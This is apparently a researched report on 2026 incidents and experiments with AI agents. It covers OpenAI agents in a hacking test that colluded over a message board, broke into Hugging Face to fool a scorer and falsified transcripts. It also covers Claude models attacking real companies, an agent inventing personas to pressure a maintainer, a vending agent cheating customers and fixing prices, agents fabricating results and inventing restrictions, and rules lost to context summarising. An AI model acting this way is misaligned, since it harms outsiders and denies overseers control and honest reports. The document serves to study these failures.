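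OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to retain them. It also added a monitor that can pause the session and alert the user. The monitor reviews the whole run, whereas the earlier controls judged one action at a time. OpenAI then restored limited access.

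When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the agent issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command had no effect because it timed out, so the low-severity rating fits the outcome better than the agent's decision to issue it.

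### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Those agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, inside sandboxes without internet access. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never planned to release. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

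METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what the agents did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from another, Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July.

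According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied part of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents did all this to pass a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Some were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used as the task required.

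The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

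METR's explanation differs from the first reports. Fortune (2026) described agents looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. METR's explanation is better supported because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. On either account, the agents were not trying to harm Hugging Face, but the company still had to replace its credentials.

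Every ExploitGym task was nominally bounded, but an impossible task can become open-ended because an agent cannot finish it honestly. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop, and rewards them for doing so.

Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although nobody with authority over the test had approved anything. Ash made the same mistake when it asked a stranger for permission to reset its owner's email.

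Other agents in the same test, with access to the same message board, refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent's sensible refusal is therefore poor evidence of how another copy of the same model will act.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Its technical report gives the sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found that agents had reached the internet.
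- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the internal server failed under the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline the next day, made repairs, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. A new message board appeared on 8 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unknown autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
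- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and by the next day it had connected its agents to the attack.

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert that ended the runs, and nine days between the start of the attack and the discovery of who was behind it. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had already gone to law enforcement.

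Staff at OpenAI had traced the message board eight days before the July outage, but the information did not reach the leaders who handled the outage and could have acted on it. Staff working to stop the agents reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but they found one more version on 29 July.

METR could not check most of this chronology. OpenAI limited the review's scope to 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response from it, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. METR's team spent six days at the company and used AI agents to read transcripts that were too long for people to read in full. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends on what OpenAI reported, though the company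 had little reason to invent an account that makes it look so careless.

The records are also slightly less reliable than they seem. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An owner who plans to audit an agent afterwards needs a log that the agent cannot alter.

OpenAI blames both its safeguards and its model. The agents ran without the instructions, automatic review and reasoning monitors that OpenAI uses elsewhere. In tests after the incident, adding ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had already improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

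The fault in the model goes back to its training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model, and that training had reinforced these attempts. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. It is therefore hard to blame the attack solely on a badly built sandbox.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that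 rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the run would probably have stopped two weeks before the attack.

### Anthropic's incidents and its change of mind

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh.

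All seven runs used hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude's job was to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also did not specify which systems it could attack.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
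|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually accepted that the target was real and stopped |
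| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort the task | Disregarded the possibility of real harm |

Anthropic started its review on 23 July and found the first three incidents within two days, but the earliest dated from April. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. Anthropic's search missed the Opus 4.6 run, which took place in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

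Anthropic had held the evidence for months. The company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the runs had ended. Its log was complete, but this did not help the victims until someone had a reason to read it.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It argued that Claude had been wrong about where it was but had otherwise done what the exercise asked, and that its most recent model had stopped by itself. Anthropic withdrew much of this in September, after a closer study found two faults in the models' judgement. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a readiness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

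The company reached this view partly by restarting the models from points within the original runs and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behaviour when given clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, although it became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results without the preceding conversation, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

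Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearly stating which systems were in scope would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but there is less reason to think it would have stopped Mythos 5.

The research model's good behaviour was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the final stages, the model continued the attack more than half the time.

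Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Jer Crane's readers made a similar mistake with his agent's confession. But Anthropic could rerun its agents to test their explanations, which hardly any owner of an agent can do.

Closing the open internet connection would have protected every victim, however the models behaved. The connection explains how Claude could reach outsiders, but not why, in four runs, Claude kept acting against a company it had identified as real.

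Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it does have experimental evidence about recklessness. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 exercises known to let models cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much. This supports the idea that rewarding shortcuts in training makes a model more willing to do damage for a score, though it doesn't prove that this happened to Mythos 5.

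Newer models did better in a simulated version of the PyPI malicious-package attack. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

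Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside partners, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. Testing partners must now keep agents offline by default, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. They must also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a description such as "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, while the instruction still applies.

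### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to see what they could do with the resources of a human attacker, and it turned off the developers' misuse filters. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all in 10 of the runs.

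In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In February, another agent had pressured Scott Shambaugh over a rejected contribution, but it used only one name.

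AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They relied on general network monitoring because the test itself was not monitored. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on alert people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

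The figure of ten runs in 122, about 8 per cent, cannot be read as the general chance that an agent will turn on outsiders, because every run gave the agent a hacking challenge, with filters off, open internet access, and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, has a different job and normally has the filters on.

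The average also hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 |

A different mix of models would have produced a different total. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 19 actions are even less suitable for calculating a rate, because most of them were part of a single agent's sustained effort.

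The test shows that this behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it. AISI had not told the agents to deceive people, and had assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told not to. It accepts that its own choices made the behaviour possible. But some agents targeted outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour. AISI remains unsure how far the agents understood that the people were real.

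AISI now requires a specific justification for giving a test access to the internet, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution. Like Anthropic, it agreed to seek an outside review by METR. According to The Decoder, METR has asked developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies.

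## Controlled experiments on long tasks, tool errors and reliability

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still be unlikely to finish a long job without one. If steps succeed or fail independently and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. An agent that gets 95 per cent of its steps right finishes a 20-step job only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99.9 per cent per step, it gets through 1,000 steps about 37 per cent of the time. An agent that answers forty emails a day, with three tool calls each, would reach 1,000 steps in just over a week.

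Both assumptions are doubtful. Agents repair some of their own errors, as when a coding agent reruns the tests after an edit, and their failures may cluster on particular kinds of task. The investigations at AI developers mostly reconstructed unusual runs, so they provide little evidence of how errors add up in ordinary work. Experiments that repeat the same tasks many times are better suited to measuring that.

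### Compounding errors and METR's time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

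Comparing these two horizons gives a rough test of the compounding argument. If an agent failed at a constant rate r per minute of task length, its chance of success on a task of t minutes would be e^(−rt). The 50 per cent horizon would be about 0.693/r and the 80 per cent horizon about 0.223/r, so the first would be about 3.1 times the second, whatever the value of r.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was nearly 11. In December 2025, METR's original suite gave it an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's inventors, rounds to 4 hours 50. The table compares a constant failure rate with a curve of METR's type drawn through those two figures:

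| Chance of success | Task length at a constant failure rate | Task length on a METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| 95% | 21 min | About 2 min |
| 99% | 4 min | About 7 seconds |

The seven-second figure extends the curve far beyond what the tasks can support, so it should not be taken literally. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort them. The 80 per cent row still shows that Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its 50 per cent horizon.

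On long tasks, by contrast, assuming a constant failure rate underestimates the chance of success. For a task that takes a person 16 hours, this assumption gives Opus 4.5 a 10 per cent chance, while the METR-type curve gives it about 33 per cent. Anyone who multiplies per-step error rates to show that agents can't do long tasks will therefore tend to be too pessimistic.

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Independent errors at a constant rate would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. Retrying does little for tasks that an agent always fails, but its owner can learn to give those tasks to someone else.

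A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same gentle curve even if agents never recovered from an error, so the ratio doesn't show that they recover well.

The ratio also depends on how METR fits its curve. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that the two horizons aren't fully independent estimates, because the curve has only two parameters. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower an agent's 80 per cent horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 falls within this range, where a small change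 in success could change the horizon a lot. The ratio of 11 is therefore only approximate, though a true ratio near 3 would be surprising given how GPT-5's results divided.

An agent with standing authority over a mailbox mostly does a long series of separate small jobs. METR stresses that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work by itself, and that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. For the mailbox, the multiplication at the start of this section gives the chance that the agent makes no mistakes in the whole series. At 99.9 per cent reliability, an agent that handles 1,000 emails will mishandle one on average. The owner may hardly notice a duplicate reply, but would notice if the agent deleted a customer's order history.

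### Horizons longer than the tests

METR's later estimates of time horizons are higher and much less certain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11 per cent, and the doubling time of the best horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person.

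In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon of 16 hours or more therefore means roughly that the agent is too capable for these tasks to measure its limit.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with new measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

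For a standing role, that weakness matters more than another doubling of the horizon on coding tasks. It is harder to check with software whether an agent should have bothered the owner about an odd invoice than whether code passes its tests.

### When a tool returns bad data

Agents also depend on tools that sometimes fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how agents respond to deliberately broken tools. Each agent had eight tools for working with files, databases, web requests and commands, and 30 tasks that each required two to seven tool calls. The experiment introduced nine kinds of fault. Some made a tool refuse access or time out, while others made it return damaged or incomplete data without an error message. Every task had a known correct answer and was designed with an alternative way to reach it.

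In each of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent gave the correct answer, admitted that it had no answer, or stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication.

| Model | Correct | Admitted failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
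| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Haiku gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek, but it fabricated in about half of its failures, compared with about one in six for DeepSeek. An owner who compared only their success rates could end up with far more wrong answers that look right by choosing Haiku.

Agents fabricated most often when the fault was truncation of the tool's output. They did so in 38.3 per cent of runs with this fault, and even DeepSeek did so in 27.2 per cent. The true rate is probably a little higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's output contained nothing to truncate. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the correct figure was $48,750. When a tool refused permission outright, agents admitted failure 78.1 per cent of the time.

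Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts incomplete data as complete the first time and builds an answer on it. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for those that repeated it once or not at all. This is the opposite of what one might expect if repeated failure put agents under pressure to produce something.

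A second experiment makes the explanation more convincing. It kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated 35.2 per cent of the time when the tool returned misleading partial data, and 16 per cent of the time when it returned an explicit statement that the data was unavailable.

The simplest of the three remedies the researchers tried was an instruction never to state a value that had not come from a tool. It reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall, but not when tool results were truncated, because an agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies. Letting the agent reason in writing before it acted also helped, since fabrication rose to 25.6 per cent without this step.

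The most elaborate remedy was a monitor that combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. The code checked whether the figures in the agent's answer appeared in the tools' output, and recalculated some totals. If something didn't match, the monitor had the agent revise its answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and fabrication fell to 10.8 per cent. An early version, which only asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

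The monitor helped least with truncated results, where fabrication was most common, reducing the rate only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. The agent's total matched the rows it had received, and in most of these runs the monitor never intervened because it responded only to error messages and there were none. If the tool had reported how many rows it should have returned, the monitor could have compared that number with the rows received.

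None of the four models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and the two Llama models are much older, so the rates can't be assumed to apply to current flagship models. The researchers also claim that the type of fault matters more than the model. On their measure, the type of fault explains 6.1 per cent of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8 per cent, so most of the variation comes from something else.

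Older agents made similar substitutions without anyone breaking their tools. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, analysed 900 records of three models working on files, spreadsheets and databases. He found four recurring patterns:

- acting before checking, such as guessing how a database was organised instead of looking;
- replacing something missing with a plausible alternative;
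- being led astray by irrelevant data;
- breaking down under load, with malformed tool calls or endless repetition.

The study is mainly useful as history, because all three models ran without extended reasoning and the sample is 30 attempts at each of ten short scenarios. Formatting errors have become less of a problem since then. The second pattern resembles what Kaynar and colleagues found a year later, and the behavior of the vending agents that invented a shopping tool or a safety report when someone asked about one.

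### Sixty days as a personal assistant

Most of these tests last minutes or hours, but *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates much longer jobs. Each of its eight simulated households or workplaces runs for 60 days and contains 24 problems, such as an insurer that lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. The agent has to notice the problems in a stream of daily events without being told what they are, contact the right people, get any approval it needs, and act before a deadline. Most of the systems start each day in a new conversation, with only saved notes, monitoring conditions and feedback carried over.

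Six systems went through every simulation three times:

| System | Identified the problem in time | Took a suitable action | Achieved the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

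Astra ran in OpenAI's own agent software while the others shared a set-up, so some of its lead may come from the software. Astra and DeepSeek noticed problems in time about equally often, but Astra resolved more of them because it acted on more of those it noticed.

Zhang and colleagues classified 1,936 failures by main cause, leaving out 160 that came only from normal limits in the simulation. In 30.2 per cent, the agent never obtained the information it needed, or failed to combine or retain it. In 21.3 per cent, it failed to take an available action or adjust one that was not working. In 18.9 per cent, it held back because of a restriction it had made up. The records were too thin to settle the cause in another 21.3 per cent, so the true shares could be somewhat different.

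More memory alone would not have prevented many of the failures. Across all the systems, 49.5 per cent of failures came after the agent had obtained the main facts in time. In the runs where the researchers could check the model's exact input, it still contained those facts at the last useful decision in 35.5 per cent of failures.

One Gemini agent noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped and tried to ask about it on day 10, when the contact was unavailable. By day 15, the people involved could be reached and the deadline was still a week away, but the agent never asked again. This is odder than a human assistant forgetting, because the two times and the user's wish to keep both appointments were in the text the agent was reading.

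The self-imposed restrictions are less familiar than the accidents and attacks described earlier, in which agents mostly did too much. On day 19, a Qwen agent's request for a rent review was rejected because its evidence did not match the procedure. The agent guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry". Five days later, it was still waiting for that entry, which nobody had required. Its notes preserved the wrong guess, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes in the AI Village preserved its belief that the computer was faulty.

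An agent that waits for permission it already has can cause harm, for example by letting an insurance policy lapse. Owners may think this is safer than deleting a database, but an agent that does nothing leaves them little to notice. Invented restrictions accounted for 29.8 per cent of Qwen's classified failures but only 2.4 per cent of Astra's, so it seems an agent can be cautious without inventing them.

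In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen model a note that falsely prohibited it from contacting someone. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts. Rewording the note without changing its meaning raised this to 8. When they corrected the note to distinguish asking a question from making a commitment, the model inquired in all 60. In 360 separate trials where the ban on contact was real, it never tried to make contact. The model therefore made more permitted inquiries without violating real bans, at least when the note was clear and there was only one decision to make.

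Reminders were less effective. The researchers restarted two stalled cases with a prompt to review unfinished work and consider following up or retrying. In each case, one of three attempts led to a suitable action, but only one of those two actions achieved the result. In the other case, the agent inquired on the deadline, day 22, and did not carry out the agreed solution until day 27. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that owners shouldn't expect a weekly reminder to fix much.

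Repeated runs also weaken the assumption that failures are independent. Problems that the same system failed in all three attempts accounted for 64.8 per cent of all failures. Yet the five systems with a common set-up all failed every attempt on only 24 of the 192 problems. A second agent on a different model might therefore catch more errors than a second attempt by the first agent, which fits Anthropic's experience with Seymour Cash, the manager that shared Claudius's blind spots.

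### Profit in a simulated vending business

In OptionWorld, a task counts as done when the user's problem is resolved. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers and customers by email. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released several stronger models, so these figures don't reflect the current ranking. They do show that an agent could stay solvent and make money over a very long simulated job, whereas Claudius had lost money in its first month at Anthropic's office.

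Opus 4.6 made its money partly through deception and collusion. It promised a customer a refund for an expired snack, then decided not to send it because every dollar counted. It misled suppliers to get better prices, and in a version with several competing agents it persuaded rivals to fix prices. Its prompt was to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so it was arguably following instructions. A human manager with the same instruction would still be expected to know that price-fixing is illegal.

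Claudius gave too much away to its customers, while Opus 4.6 cheated them. Judging the two by final balance would count Claudius as a failure and reward Opus 4.6 for cheating. An owner who judged a shop agent by its monthly profit would also reward cheating, at least until customers complained.

### Rules that disappear when the software summarises

Summer Yue suspected that her agent deleted emails because compaction had removed her instruction to wait. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether this can happen.

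*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) comes closest to her case. An agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was told to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but "don't act until I tell you to." Before its context was compacted into a summary, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8 per cent), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions in which the instruction was lost (37 per cent).

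When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agents broke a rule they had just received. All the sessions were variations on 20 starting points and used a single model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Yue's explanation is now more plausible than it was in February, though the experiment can't establish what happened to her own agent.

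*The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the effect more clearly. In one example, an agent has to restore a failed service and has an earlier version available, but must wait for the release owner's approval before using it. Agents never crossed such limits when the summary kept them, but did so in 87 per cent of runs when the summary left them out and kept the goal. This figure measures how often agents cross a limit that is missing from the summary, not how often compaction removes one. Whatever the summary said, agents could cross a limit only if they had the means to carry out the forbidden action.

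The problem affects more than one company's models. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven model families and four ways of summarising, and found that agents reliably refused a forbidden action while the policy was in view, then performed it after their context was summarised. The paper proposes keeping the policy out of the summarising and reinserting it unchanged each time. This reduced violations to zero in the main test and added about 47 tokens, although a simple version of the method still failed in some harder tests.

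Real sessions give a better idea of how often rules disappear. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, in which users had set 269 rules before a compaction. The next summary kept about 81 per cent of them. If every later compaction kept the same share, about 35 per cent would remain after five compactions. The losses may well slow, since a rule that survives one summary is probably prominent enough to survive the next, but an agent that works for months will go through far more than five.

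The summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore retain its task but lose the limits its owner set, and the owner will see work continuing as normal.

Compaction does not explain every broken rule. In the same study, agents worked on a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three on average, but the agents had started cheating before then. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that prohibitions weaken over a long conversation even when their text is still in the context window, while agents keep following instructions to do something, such as adding a required phrase. An agent that relies on written instructions needs the text of a rule, but having the text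 does not ensure that it follows the rule.

### Simulations and real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from ordinary jobs: software must be able to score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. The benchmark does track a large improvement on this kind of work, so Witkin's conclusion that it reveals almost nothing of substance goes too far. But an agent running an account faces the conditions these tasks leave out, because it can't take back an email and other people are trying to get something from it.

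OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks from the company's own research work. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the type of work, which a single time-horizon figure would not show. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those in writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

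These rates are well below what Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would suggest. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark forecasts badly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right about the gap, but its size is harder to judge because the models, tasks and definitions of success all differ, and because OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks still more than doubled in seven months.

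Simulations can also make agents look worse than they are. OptionWorld limits how many records an agent may inspect, a restriction that a real assistant with access to the whole mailbox might not face. But a simulation lets researchers know the right answer, rerun the same day with one note changed, and count the occasions when an agent should have acted but did nothing, which they cannot do with a real shop.

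Simulated people respond only in ways the simulation's designers provided for. A simulated customer who never gets a refund doesn't tell her friends or call her bank, and a simulated supplier loses no money when an agent lies to it. Real trials have included events that few designers would have thought to write, such as a shop assistant ignoring the agent to serve customers, or two doctors wanting to buy a mug while the manager was offline.

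## What usage data and surveys show about supervision

The damage an agent can do depends on how much authority its owner gives it and how soon somebody notices a mistake. Researchers decide both in an experiment, so records of ordinary use are needed to find out what owners do. Most of these records belong to the companies that sell agents.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of agents' tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. The figures come from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude. Claude labelled each call after reading its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far.

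The 73 per cent figure is best read as an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the calls, not as the share of calls that a person approved. When Anthropic checked a sample of the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, for example when the agent is moderating a user's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. It also acknowledges that customers may review an agent's work later, outside the API, where Anthropic cannot see them.

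At a rate of 0.8 per cent, about 80 of every 10,000 calls are irreversible. An agent that answers forty emails a day with three tool calls each would make 10,000 calls in about twelve weeks. But the average understates the risk for that agent, which would take more than 3,000 irreversible actions in that time, because one call in three sends an email and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

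The average is low partly because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. A coding agent may edit and test files hundreds of times in one job, and most edits are easy to undo. Sampling by call gives that agent more weight than one that makes a single bank transfer a week. The reversibility label is also a guess, because it depends on facts outside the transcript. For example, whether the deletion at PocketOS was reversible depended on backups at Railway that neither the agent nor Jer Crane knew about.

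People were less involved in the harder work. Anthropic found human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. It also had Claude score groups of similar calls for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Some of the most autonomous groups resemble jobs with standing authority:

| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
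|---|---|---|
| Checking that systems are working during heartbeats | 8.0 | 1.1 |
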